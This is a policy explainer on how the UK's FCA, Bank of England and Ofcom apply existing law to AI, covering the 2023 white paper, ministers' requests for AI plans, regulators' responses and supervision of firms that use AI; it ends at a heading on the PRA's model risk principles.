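# How UK financial and communications regulators approach AI safety: the FCA, the Bank of England and Ofcom

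## The three regulators and the law they work under

The United Kingdom has no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers instead expect existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors, under the laws they already enforce. In finance, these regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, and the Bank of England, the central bank, which supervises banks and insurers and watches for threats to the whole financial system. In communications, the regulator is Ofcom, the Office of Communications, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and a large part of the internet.

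Parliament did not have modern AI in mind when it gave these bodies their powers. The main financial Act dates from 2000 and the main communications Act from 2003. Even the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, began its passage through Parliament eight months before ChatGPT appeared. What a regulator can do about a faulty or dangerous AI model therefore depends on whom its Act allows it to command. A bank that uses a model is usually covered, but the company that trained the model often is not.

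### The 2023 white paper and its five principles

The policy of leaving AI to existing regulators dates from 29 March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A white paper is a formal statement of policy and has no legal force. Ministers chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same tool carries different risks in different settings. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same treatment as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Existing regulators have the sector knowledge needed to judge the difference, and ministers thought a new AI regulator would cause confusion and clash with them.

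They also declined to give AI a legal definition, and instead described it by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. AI systems are adaptive in that they infer patterns from data and can do things their programmers did not foresee, which makes their results hard to explain. The systems are autonomous in that some make decisions without continuing human control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

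In place of rules, the government gave regulators five principles to apply within their own fields:

1. Safety, security and robustness. AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the organisations behind them should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability. Transparency means telling the people concerned how, when and why an AI system is in use. Explainability is the extent to which they can understand how it reaches its decisions. The higher the risk, the more of both a regulator should expect.
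3. Fairness. AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes. Each regulator is to work out what this means in its own field, and ministers named the FCA's rulebook as one place where a sector already has fairness requirements.
4. Accountability and governance. Somebody must effectively oversee the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of responsibility from research through to everyday operation.
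5. Contestability and redress. Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The white paper's principles did not change the law. Ministers said that legislating early could hold back innovation. They expected to place a duty on regulators, "when parliamentary time allows", to have due regard to the principles, but kept the option of dropping it if the voluntary phase went well. Some regulators had already told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. This was a fair concern, because the principles are not enforceable, and a supervisor who finds that a bank cannot explain its credit model has to point to a breach of some financial rule. The gap is clearest for the fifth principle, since the government stated that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress.

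This arrangement remained in place after the change of government in 2024. In September 2026, the framework still rested on separate bodies of law such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

### The FCA

The FCA works mainly under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Section 1B of that Act, *The FCA's general duties*, requires the FCA, so far as is reasonably possible, to act compatibly with its strategic objective and advance at least one of its three operational objectives. The strategic objective is to ensure that the relevant markets function well. The operational objectives are to secure an appropriate degree of protection for consumers, to protect and enhance the integrity of the UK financial system, and to promote effective competition in consumers'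 interests.

Parliament has since given the FCA a secondary objective, which, according to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*, is to help the UK economy compete internationally and grow over the medium to long term. The FCA therefore has a legal reason to help firms adopt AI, but a stronger one to stop them when adoption would hurt customers. None of its objectives concerns the safety of AI as such, so a model's tendency to deceive or to exceed its instructions falls within the FCA's remit when it threatens a consumer or a market.

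The FCA's powers apply mainly to regulated firms, which are companies authorised by the FCA or by the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. There are tens of thousands of them, from high street banks to one-person mortgage brokers. The FCA can write rules for these firms, demand documents, make them pay for an independent expert to examine their systems, restrict what business they do, fine them and, in the most serious cases, take away their authorisation.

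### The Bank of England, the PRA and the FPC

Two parts of the Bank of England deal with AI in different ways. One, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), supervises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms under the same Act of 2000. Its general objective, according to the FCA Handbook's *statutory objectives*, is to promote the safety and soundness of those firms. It also has an insurance objective, which is to help secure an appropriate degree of protection for policyholders. "Safety" here means that the firm can absorb losses and keep running. A PRA supervisor looking at an AI model wants to know whether it could misprice a bank's loans or take the bank's payments offline. The FCA supervises the conduct of the same firms, so a large bank has two supervisors who may each ask about the same model for different reasons.

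The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) focuses on the whole financial system rather than single firms. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, it must help the Bank protect and enhance financial stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. A model that would be harmless in one bank could interest the FPC if most banks used it and it led them all to sell the same assets at the same time. The committee doesn't supervise companies itself, but it can direct the FCA and the PRA to use certain tools specified by the Treasury, most of which concern how much capital banks hold or how much they lend. On anything else it makes recommendations. If it makes one to the FCA or the PRA on a "comply or explain" basis, they must act on it or give their reasons for refusing. It can also advise the Treasury that an activity should be regulated.

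### Ofcom

Ofcom's principal duty, under section 3 of the Communications Act 2003, is to further the interests of citizens in communications matters and of consumers in the relevant markets, where appropriate by promoting competition. Under that Act and the broadcasting statutes, it licenses television and radio stations and sets conditions for telecoms companies. The Online Safety Act 2023 extended its authority to a much larger group of online service providers. Ofcom must now also work towards adequate protection of citizens from harm arising from content on these services, and providers are to achieve that protection through their systems and processes.

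Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom checks whether a company has assessed the risk that people will encounter illegal material, or that children will encounter harmful material, and whether it has taken proportionate steps to reduce that risk. It does not rule on individual posts. An image generator built into a platform can be one source of such risk. The duties fall mainly on search services and on user-to-user services, where people can encounter content from other users. Ofcom can demand information from the companies that run these services, investigate them and fine them. It is harder to say how a chatbot fits these categories, because Parliament wrote them for social media and search engines.

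### The regulatory perimeter

The regulatory perimeter is the line between what a regulator oversees and what it does not. In finance, it is defined by activity. Under section 19 of the 2000 Act, nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom without authorisation or an exemption, and doing so is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. An activity is regulated only if it is of a kind the Treasury has specified by order, such as accepting deposits or advising on investments, and somebody carries it on by way of business. The FCA publishes guidance on where the perimeter falls, but it cannot add to the activities the Treasury has specified.

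Training a language model is not on the list, so a technology company could sell the same model to every bank in the country and remain outside the perimeter, provided it did none of the listed things itself. Parliament has made one important exception by letting the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system.

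Ofcom's perimeter covers any service that fits one of the Act's descriptions and has sufficient links with the United Kingdom, wherever its owner is based. The duties apply automatically, and a website does not need a licence from Ofcom before it opens. A Californian company with many British users can therefore owe duties to Ofcom, while one that only supplies a model to a British bank may owe none to the FCA.

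The white paper acknowledged that dividing AI oversight among regulators with separate remits would leave gaps. It gave the example of self-driving cars. Road safety law works largely by licensing human drivers, and regulators could not by themselves adapt it to a vehicle without a driver. The white paper said regulators should raise serious risks that fall into such gaps with government, which could change a regulator's remit or legislate.

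### Developers and deployers

A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, trains an AI model and offers it to others. A deployer uses a model in its own service, as a bank or a social media platform might. UK government guidance to regulators on the five principles uses the same terms. One company can be both. Google trains its Gemini models and also uses them in its own search engine.

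Suppose a British bank buys access to an American developer's model and uses it to answer customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The model wrongly tells some of them that they have no right to a payment plan. As a regulated firm, the bank is responsible for what it tells customers, even when it uses bought-in software to do so. The FCA can ask for the bank's records, require it to compensate the customers and fine it. The developer holds no authorisation and has carried on no regulated activity, so the FCA cannot use these supervisory powers to make it retrain the model or hand over its test results. The bank can ask the developer to do both if its contract allows. If the same fault appears at forty banks, the FCA can pursue all forty, but none of them can fix the model.

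Ministers recognised this problem in their 2023 white paper. They wrote that legal responsibility should go to whoever is best able to identify, assess and mitigate the risk, and accepted that current law might place it on someone else. But they feared that putting liability on businesses that merely use AI could discourage adoption, and that putting too much on developers of general-purpose models, whose customers might do anything with them, would hamper innovation. They concluded that it was "too soon" to decide.

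The government's tone has since changed. A spokesperson told Business Quarter in September 2026 that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026), though that promise does not commit the government to any particular bill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November, found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The committee added that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction build most of the most advanced ones. The firms' location is only part of the difficulty, though. Ofcom has duties to enforce against foreign companies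 because Parliament passed an Act that covers what those companies do, but no such Act covers the training of models.

### Other bodies with a hand in AI

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law across the whole economy, so its powers cover developers that train models on personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, also in all sectors. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but it is a government research body with no power to make a company do anything.

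The institute sees frontier models more closely than any other public body in Britain. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, said that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and confirmed that they were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It also said that ministers had spent the preceding weeks in talks with the developers and the American government to retain access to models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee this access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The regulators, by contrast, have legal powers over many companies but see less of the models themselves.

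### Which department is now in charge

Until July 2026 the answer for both AI policy and online safety was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Prime Minister then broke it up. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, lists where the pieces went:

| Responsibility | Department since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
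| Online safety, telecoms and media, which are Ofcom's territory | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| Science, new technology sectors and support for innovative firms | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), formerly the Department for Business and Trade |

Financial services policy is not among the transfers and stays with the Treasury. A new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister. The white paper had cited his 2023 review of technology regulation for the view that rushing to regulate AI would stifle innovation.

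The division of responsibilities is less clear than the table suggests. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) records that three senior ministers, including the heads of BIST and DCMS, wrote to MPs about the changes on 8 September. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), they explained that the Cabinet Office leads on overall AI strategy while BIST keeps AI growth, innovation and infrastructure, and that responsibility for a few policy areas was still unsettled. Announcements now carry the names of several bodies. The Cabinet Office and BIST jointly issued the AI minister's October speech, and DCMS and the AI Security Institute both appear on the Cabinet Office's press release of the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

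Older documents may use department names that are now out of date. In January 2026, Kendall and Kyle asked 19 regulators, in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, to publish AI plans and report on them every year. They wrote as the heads of DSIT and the Department for Business and Trade. Six months later, before the first annual reports could be due, one of those departments no longer existed and the other had a new name.

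## How ministers asked for AI plans and what the regulators published

Ministers made their first general request for AI plans in February 2024, under the previous government, when they asked each regulator to publish its "strategic approach" to AI. They made their second in a January 2026 letter, this time asking for a plan to "enable safe AI-powered innovation". Since the first request, the FCA, the Bank of England and Ofcom have published six main documents on AI. None of them creates a new rule, but they are useful to outsiders because each regulator explains which of its existing rules it thinks apply to AI, and sometimes what those rules don't cover.

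### The letters of February 2024

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote to Ofcom on 1 February 2024 and thanked it for its early research on AI (Donelan, 2024, *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*). Regulation Tomorrow, a blog on financial regulation, reported that she and Bim Afolami, the Treasury minister responsible for the City of London, sent joint letters to the FCA and the Bank of England.

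A parallel letter to the CMA gives the reasoning. Donelan and Badenoch (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, explained that people who had commented on the white paper wanted to be sure regulators were taking AI seriously. Companies needed more detail so that they could prepare, and civil society needed it to scrutinise what was going on. The ministers therefore asked for an update by 30 April 2024 and suggested eight things to cover:

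- how AI falls within the regulator's responsibilities, and which laws give it powers over AI
- what it is already doing to adopt the five principles, with concrete examples
- what guidance it has issued or plans to issue
- how it assesses and manages AI risks in its sector, from bias and discrimination to cyber security, privacy and deliberate misuse
- where its responsibilities overlap with those of other regulators
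- what it has done with those regulators about shared problems
- what staff, budget and skills it has for AI, and what it still needs
- what it will do over the next 12 months

The FCA and the Bank received much the same list.

Regulators were not obliged to answer the ministers' letters. The ministers cited no statutory power, called the white paper's framework "non-statutory for the time being", and told the CMA that, as an independent regulator, it was best placed to decide the form and substance of its update. They offered the eight items as things regulators "may want to consider". The government has stronger instruments than a letter. Ofcom, for example, must have regard to the UK government's *Statement of Strategic Priorities* for telecoms, radio spectrum and post when it exercises its regulatory functions.

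Ministers relied on publicity instead, publishing the letters and then the replies. The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024), a web page of 1 May, lists updates from 13 regulators, including the FCA, the Bank and Ofcom. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, noted that the Office for Product Safety and Standards had yet to publish a plan. It thought the best replies came from the FCA, Ofcom, the ICO and the CMA, which already worked together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and had more expertise to draw on than most.

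### The letters of January 2026

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 also asked regulators to report on AI, but with a different focus. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 asked them to explain how their work supported AI innovation. Ministers marked the plan's first anniversary by writing to 19 regulators.

Kendall and Kyle asked each regulator for a plan by May 2026 and suggested four kinds of step. A regulator could publish guidance on how existing rules apply to uses of AI and to new AI products. It could make sure its approval processes work for products that keep changing after approval. It could look at ways of releasing anonymised or synthetic data to help people build AI systems. If uncertainty about the rules was holding firms back, it could create sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms can test products. They said each regulator should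 then report every year on how its approach had enabled innovation and growth.

Both times, ministers asked how existing rules apply to AI. In 2024 they also asked explicitly about risks, and about the staff and money available to deal with them. The 2026 template does not contain the word "risk" or mention the white paper's five principles. Ministers still wanted AI to be safe, and gave the commercial reason that adoption depends on public confidence in its safety.

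The request for a yearly report has the same slant. Ministers wanted the report to cover actions, outcomes, "transparent metrics" and lessons learned, and to identify any changes needed to remove barriers to AI adoption. A regulator could fully meet that request with figures on sandboxes and new products, without counting the customers harmed by AI systems.

Ministers also sought more involvement in the drafting. In 2024 they had left form and substance to the regulator, but in 2026 they asked it to work closely with their own department and its sponsor department. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 3 March, Narayan (2026) added that the plans should include "clear, ambitious goals", words that are not in the published template.

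None of this made the plans compulsory, because the template again cites no statute. The UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), the web page that accompanied the letters, says the regulators "must" report on their progress every year, but in the template ministers only ask them to.

### Why the list leaves out Ofcom

The 19 recipients include the FCA and the PRA but not Ofcom. Ministers said on the same page that they had picked regulators whose sectors offered the greatest potential for AI, and gave law, finance and the life sciences as examples. They did not explain why they left out Ofcom, which oversees some of the country's heaviest users of AI.

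Of the 13 regulators that replied in 2024, Ofcom, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Office for Nuclear Regulation are missing from the 2026 list. Ofcom may be missing because the government had other ways of steering it. The UK government's *Ofcom growth goals 2026 to 2027* sets separate targets, such as plans for new forms of spectrum licensing by the third quarter of that year. This is a guess, and it does not explain the other two absences.

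The omission made little practical difference, because Ofcom published a new edition of its strategic approach on 4 June 2026 anyway. Ofcom described it as a response to the request in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Wiggin's *Ofcom publishes Strategic Approach to AI*, a law firm's note, links the document to the call that ministers made earlier in 2026. Ofcom did not mention the January letter when explaining why it published the document.

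### How the financial regulators answered in 2024

The FCA published its *AI Update* on 22 April 2024, eight days before the deadline. It described itself as "technology-agnostic", meaning that its rules do not usually require or forbid any particular technology. It looks at the risks that a firm's use of a technology creates for customers and markets. It argued that many risks of AI are not unique to AI, so existing rules can deal with them.

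Most of the document lists the FCA rules that serve each of the government's five principles. It relies heavily on two sets of rules. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals answerable for defined areas of a firm's business, including any AI used there.

The FCA warned that a firm might not meet the Consumer Duty's requirement to act in good faith if its use of AI builds in or amplifies bias and some groups of customers get worse results, unless it can justify the difference objectively. The FCA also noted that AI risk assessments will favour some customers and could shut others out of the market.

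The fifth principle, contestability and redress, already applies to some extent in finance. Anyone unhappy with an AI decision about a loan can complain to the bank, and then take the complaint for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award redress. The complaint is always against the bank, even if another company built the model.

The FCA worried that a few big technology firms might dominate cloud services and AI model development, and could then offer their products to banks on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis. A bank in that position would struggle to get a contract that lets it demand fixes or test results. The FCA responded by continuing to work with the CMA on these markets and noting that the Treasury could one day designate an AI supplier as a critical third party.

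The Bank of England and the PRA replied on the same day, in a letter from two deputy governors, Woods and Breeden (2024), to Donelan and Afolami. An annex went through the five principles. According to Regulation Tomorrow, they picked out four areas where firms might benefit from more clarity about the rules: data management, model risk management (the checks a bank makes on any model it relies on), governance, and operational resilience together with the risks from outside suppliers. They considered the five principles broadly consistent with their own approach and thought the existing framework was adequate.

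These four areas mainly concern safety and accountability. On transparency, fairness and redress, the law firm Travers Smith noted in its briefing *The FCA and Bank of England's "strategic approach" to AI* that both regulators referred to data protection law, which the ICO enforces. This makes sense for a prudential supervisor, since a bank can be solvent even if its credit model treats some applicants unfairly.

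Ofcom published first, on 26 March. It wrote that the five principles were broadly aligned with the thinking behind its regimes, and took most of its examples from online safety (Ofcom, 2024). Unlike the FCA, it did not go through its rulebook principle by principle.

| | FCA | Bank of England and PRA | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Rules on skill and care, risk management, operational resilience and outsourcing | Model risk management; operational resilience and supplier risk | Risk assessments under the Online Safety Act; telecoms security duties |
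| Transparency and explainability | No rule specific to AI; honest and clear communication with customers; data protection law | Data protection law | Openness from online services about their safety measures and decisions |
| Fairness | Consumer Duty; guidance on vulnerable customers; equality and data protection law | Data protection law | Users' control over what they see and whom they deal with online; fairness under the Broadcasting Code |
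| Accountability and governance | Senior Managers Regime; rules on governance and controls | Governance | Governance measures in draft online safety codes; broadcasters' responsibility for AI-made material |
| Contestability and redress | Complaints procedures; Financial Ombudsman Service; data protection law | Data protection law | Easy ways for users to report harmful content |
| Commitments in 2024 | Third survey of AI use with the Bank; study of how firms deploy AI; exploring an AI sandbox | Third survey with the FCA; analysis of AI's effects on financial stability | Online safety codes; research on testing models and detecting synthetic media; guidance to broadcasters as needed |
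| Commitments and initiatives in 2026 | Live testing of AI with firms; a larger sandbox; no extra AI rules planned | Fourth survey; more work on model risk; report from its AI Consortium; yearly progress reports | Research on chatbots and AI companions; findings on telecoms customers; enforcement over AI-related harm online |

Lawyers who advise financial firms were not greatly impressed by the FCA's account of its approach to AI in 2024. BCLP complained that it had failed to "materially advance" anyone's practical understanding of that approach. Travers Smith acknowledged that a cynic would expect any regulator to find its own rules adequate, to avoid looking inattentive. It still thought the conclusion reasonable for rules based on outcomes, and advised firms to be ready to explain how they have identified and managed the risks of their AI if a supervisor asks.

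Both comments seem right. A compliance officer could use the FCA's document to find the relevant rules, but it contains no worked example showing, for instance, how much a lender must be able to explain about a credit model to satisfy the FCA.

### How the financial regulators answered in 2026

The Bank and the PRA replied early, on 1 April, to the letter of 28 January from the Chancellor, the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary (Breeden and Woods, 2026). On 16 April, the Treasury Committee published another reply from the Bank, this one to the committee's own report on AI in finance (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

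According to the deputy governors, ministers used the PRA's version of the January letter to ask them to agree a suitable timeline in the first half of 2026. The version sent to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) kept the template's May date. Ministers had addressed the PRA, but the reply also covers the wider Bank, including its work on financial stability.

Much of the letter describes work already under way. The PRA had made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026, which means supervisors will raise it in their regular discussions with firms. It intended to build on its 2023 principles for model risk management, using examples of good practice collected from firms. The Bank and the FCA would run their survey of AI use for the fourth time. Their AI Consortium, a group of public and private sector members set up in May 2025, would report during the year on four subjects:

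- concentration, including dependence on a small number of outside model providers
- the spread of AI into uses that matter more for financial stability, such as credit assessment and trading
- how far anyone can explain the output of generative AI
- the possibility that AI speeds up contagion in financial markets

The deputy governors also reported on three round tables held in late 2025 with large international banks, smaller and UK-focused banks, and insurers. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance. Most also saw no case for a Bank sandbox, because they thought the FCA's testing schemes were enough. Their views are useful evidence of what the industry wants, but regulated firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, and no one at the round tables represented their customers.

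The letter contains little on the template's other suggestions. It has no proposal for releasing data to AI developers and nothing on approving products that change after approval. Breeden and Woods proposed using the PRA's existing Business Plan and Annual Report for the yearly report, which saves work but means readers will have to find the AI passages among material on the PRA's other work.

It is less clear which document serves as the FCA's answer. The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* restates its policy of relying on existing frameworks without extra AI regulations. It also describes two practical schemes, AI Live Testing and a "Supercharged Sandbox" supported by the chip company Nvidia. In the spring the FCA reopened its AI Input Zone, which collects views on AI, and asked for responses by 19 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for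 AI*. These activities do not amount to a single plan that an outsider could check a year later.

The ICO (2026) published a reply on 29 May that refers to the January letter, reports progress on the strategy the ICO issued a year earlier, and sets out its work for the next 12 months.

The Treasury then published its own plan for the sector, the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), dated 14 July. It keeps the technology-neutral framework, which the Treasury said firms strongly preferred to new regimes for AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the Treasury also wanted clearer guidance from the regulators so that adoption would not stall or become uneven. The lawyers had made a similar complaint two years earlier.

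### Ofcom's three editions

Of the three regulators, only Ofcom has published a separate AI strategy every year, and its successive editions reflect the government's change of emphasis.

The 2024 edition is largely about risk. Ofcom listed three kinds of concern: synthetic media, such as deepfake pornography and cloned voices; personalisation, which can lead to people seeing harmful material or being charged different prices; and security and resilience. It then set out its powers under each Act, as ministers had asked. Its stated policy was to focus on the services people use rather than the underlying technology, so in practice a model comes to Ofcom's attention through the company that offers it to the public.

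A year later, Ofcom (2025) reversed the order, saying it was focusing mainly on the opportunities and leaving the risks to a later chapter. It kept the same three headings for risk. It stressed that companies could deploy AI without first asking its permission, and that it operates with a "bias against intervention". It also observed that the benefits of AI tend to go to businesses first, while the risks fall mainly on consumers.

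Ofcom (2026) combined the two halves under the title "safe and secure AI adoption". It uses Ofcom's own regulatory principles as its framework, whereas the 2024 edition used the government's five. Eight case studies describe work in progress. The tone on harm is sharper than the year before, partly because more had gone wrong. Ofcom cited the misuse of chatbots, the spread of apps that make fake nude images, and its own investigation into the Grok chatbot on X.

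The 2026 edition also covers AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. Ofcom examined eleven uses of agents across its sectors and marked six as live, including software that writes and deploys its own code and tools that remove harmful posts without human review. It set out benefits and drawbacks for each use. For instance, an agent that moderates content can keep up with a large platform, but it may take down lawful posts, and the platform may be unable to explain why.

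### Telecoms and broadcasting

Most public discussion of Ofcom and AI is about online safety. Ofcom has firmer control in its older sectors because it deals with a known set of licensed or regulated companies there.

One concern in telecoms is that AI makes scam calls and messages harder to spot, because it can imitate a relative's voice or write a convincing text message. Ofcom's "general conditions" for phone companies, set under the Communications Act 2003, allow it to instruct a company to block a number or service because of fraud or misuse. Blocking works equally well whether a person or a machine is speaking, but it doesn't affect the voice-cloning tool that the fraudster used.

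Network security is the other main concern. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gives Ofcom a duty to ensure that providers take appropriate measures to identify, reduce and prepare for security risks. Ofcom said in 2024 that it would use its powers to investigate reported breaches and establish whether AI was involved. It also asked companies how they were building generative AI into their systems and what checks they made on their suppliers. Ofcom can ask about an AI developer's product in this way, but the telecoms company has to find out the answer.

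This work became more urgent when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, which raised widespread concern about cyber attacks. Ofcom, with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, updated companies on what frontier models meant for their security. Ofcom has since been asking network operators how they use AI to defend themselves and whether its rules discourage them from doing so. Operators must closely oversee their security controls, which is difficult when they can't fully check an AI tool's reasoning.

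Ofcom is also studying the use of AI in networks. It and Digital Catapult, an innovation agency, have run a facility where equipment makers can test AI in mobile networks. AI could predict faults, move capacity to where demand is highest and save power. Ofcom expects that AI agents may eventually do some of this by themselves. It warned that one mistaken decision could then set off others in infrastructure the whole country depends on, and that an operator might struggle to explain the incident afterwards.

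Ofcom planned to publish research in the second half of 2026 on how AI changes customers' experience of dealing with phone and broadband companies. It was considering whether its rules need to change to protect vulnerable customers, people at greater risk of fraud, and those who are uncomfortable using AI tools. This is one of the few places in the six documents where a regulator says which rules it might rewrite because of AI.

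In April 2023, Ofcom settled who is responsible for synthetic media in broadcasting by telling broadcasters that the existing Broadcasting Code applies to it. If a channel shows a deepfake that treats somebody unfairly, the channel is responsible. The company whose model produced the images has no licence and no duties under the Code.

Much of Ofcom's later work in this field has been research. It has talked to public service broadcasters and news providers about AI in the newsroom, and to studios and production companies about AI in programme-making. It found that uncertainty over copyright, a shortage of skills, worries about reputation and the limits of the technology were holding companies back from using AI. It also identified risks, including a loss of trust in news and the difficulty of checking synthetic material during live broadcasts. Ofcom has not proposed a new broadcasting rule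 for AI, but it has said that the work might eventually lead to industry standards and that it could bring companies together to coordinate voluntarily.

Ofcom uses AI in this work too. An AI translator helps it assess complaints about programmes in other languages and has freed the equivalent of seven full-time staff for other tasks. It is also piloting language models to analyse news content on a larger scale.

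### Four tests for a plan

None of these documents has legal force, so an outsider has to judge them by whether people can use them to hold the regulator to account. Named risks, named powers, admitted gaps and dated commitments all make that easier. The FCA's *AI Update* of 2024, the Bank and PRA's letter of April 2026 and Ofcom's 2026 edition are a fair sample, though the FCA's is two years older and responded to a different request.

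All three regulators name risks, and Ofcom is the most detailed because it ties each risk to a particular use of AI. Breeden and Woods are brief, but their four subjects for the AI Consortium are specific to finance, starting with dependence on outside model providers. The FCA is clearest about harm to individual customers, such as being excluded from a product by an automated risk assessment.

The FCA explains its powers best. It cites its rules by number, so that a firm or a complainant can look them up, and it explains how a customer gets redress. Ofcom names the Acts it would use and says it will open investigations where services break the Online Safety Act. The Bank and PRA's letter is weak on powers. They refer to the model risk principles and to supervisors' conversations with firms, but do not say what the PRA could do if a bank's use of AI turned out to be unsafe.

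The regulators openly admitted few gaps. The FCA stated that its framework "does not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI systems", and relied instead on general duties to communicate honestly and clearly. This admission is useful because firms and customers can learn from it that no FCA rule sets a standard for explaining a model. Ofcom was less direct. It promised to use its existing powers to prevent harm "to the extent that we can", and said it was preparing for new ones under the Crime and Policing Act and new legislation on schools and children's wellbeing. This suggests that some AI services lay beyond its reach, but Ofcom did not list them. Breeden and Woods wrote only that they were keeping under review whether "further action or guardrails might be needed". None of the three regulators stated directly that it cannot give orders to a company merely because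 that company trains a model.

The plans also give few dates. Travers Smith observed that most of the future work in the 2024 financial papers had no timeline. The Bank and PRA's 2026 letter is somewhat better, promising the survey, the Consortium's report and another set of round tables within the year. Ofcom named the half-year for its telecoms findings and the season for its consultation on fraudulent advertising, but most of its plan consists of things it will "continue" to do, "explore" or "monitor".

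Ofcom publishes a new edition each year, so readers can at least check whether it did what it promised. In 2024 it promised research on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output, and it had published a paper by the 2025 edition. In 2025 it promised work on watermarks and on AI in search engines, and both had appeared by 2026. Guidance has been slower. In 2025 Ofcom said that the mobile network study would feed into guidance for operators on resilience, but a year later it still said only that its research on AI in networks "may lead to" expectations in future guidance.

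## Supervising financial firms that use AI

The financial regulators base their AI plans on the claim that rules written for other purposes already cover AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the rules they usually cite: the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime, the PRA's principles on model risk, and the rules on outsourcing and operational resilience. These put duties on the firm or on people who work there, and none of them bans any kind of AI.

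### The Consumer Duty

The Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes by acting in good faith, avoiding causing foreseeable harm, and helping retail customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA also describes what it wants in four areas, which A&O Shearman summarises in *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty*. Products should be fit for purpose and aimed at the right people, prices should represent fair value, communications should be clear, fair and timely, and customer support should work for as long as the customer has the product.

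The rule on foreseeable harm matters most for AI. Banks know that language models sometimes produce fluent but false answers. A bank that uses one to answer customers' questions can foresee that some customers will get wrong answers, so it has to check for these errors before and after launch.

Firms must also monitor how their customers fare. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) summarises the review of this monitoring that the FCA published on 27 July 2026. A small firm may watch a short list of indicators, provided it can show how it finds and deals with harm to customers. Monitoring outcomes suits AI fairly well, because a lender can notice that its model rejects too many disabled applicants without knowing why. But averages can hide rare failures. A chatbot that misleads one customer in 500 could still score well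 in a satisfaction survey.

The FCA decided not to give customers the right to sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty, so they depend on the complaints process and the ombudsman.

### The Senior Managers Regime

Every firm under this regime must tell the regulators what each of its senior managers is responsible for. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can penalise a manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager is therefore not liable merely because an AI system went wrong.

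It is less clear which manager that would be, because several people may approve an AI tool, introduce it and monitor its performance, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The FCA and the PRA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that firms do not need a new senior role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus in many firms to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology. That works for a system failure but less well for bad advice, where the chief operations officer may have bought the tool, the head of retail banking may have decided what to use it for, and the chief risk officer may have approved it.

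According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some in the industry argued that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect that understanding. Its position is easier to defend if "understanding" means knowing how the system behaves and what controls surround it, since bank executives have not read all the code in their payment systems either. A manager can still ask how staff tested a chatbot, what it is not allowed to discuss and who can switch it off. The position would be harder to defend if the FCA expected managers to explain why a frontier model gave a particular answer, because the model's developer often cannot do so.

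### The PRA's model risk principles

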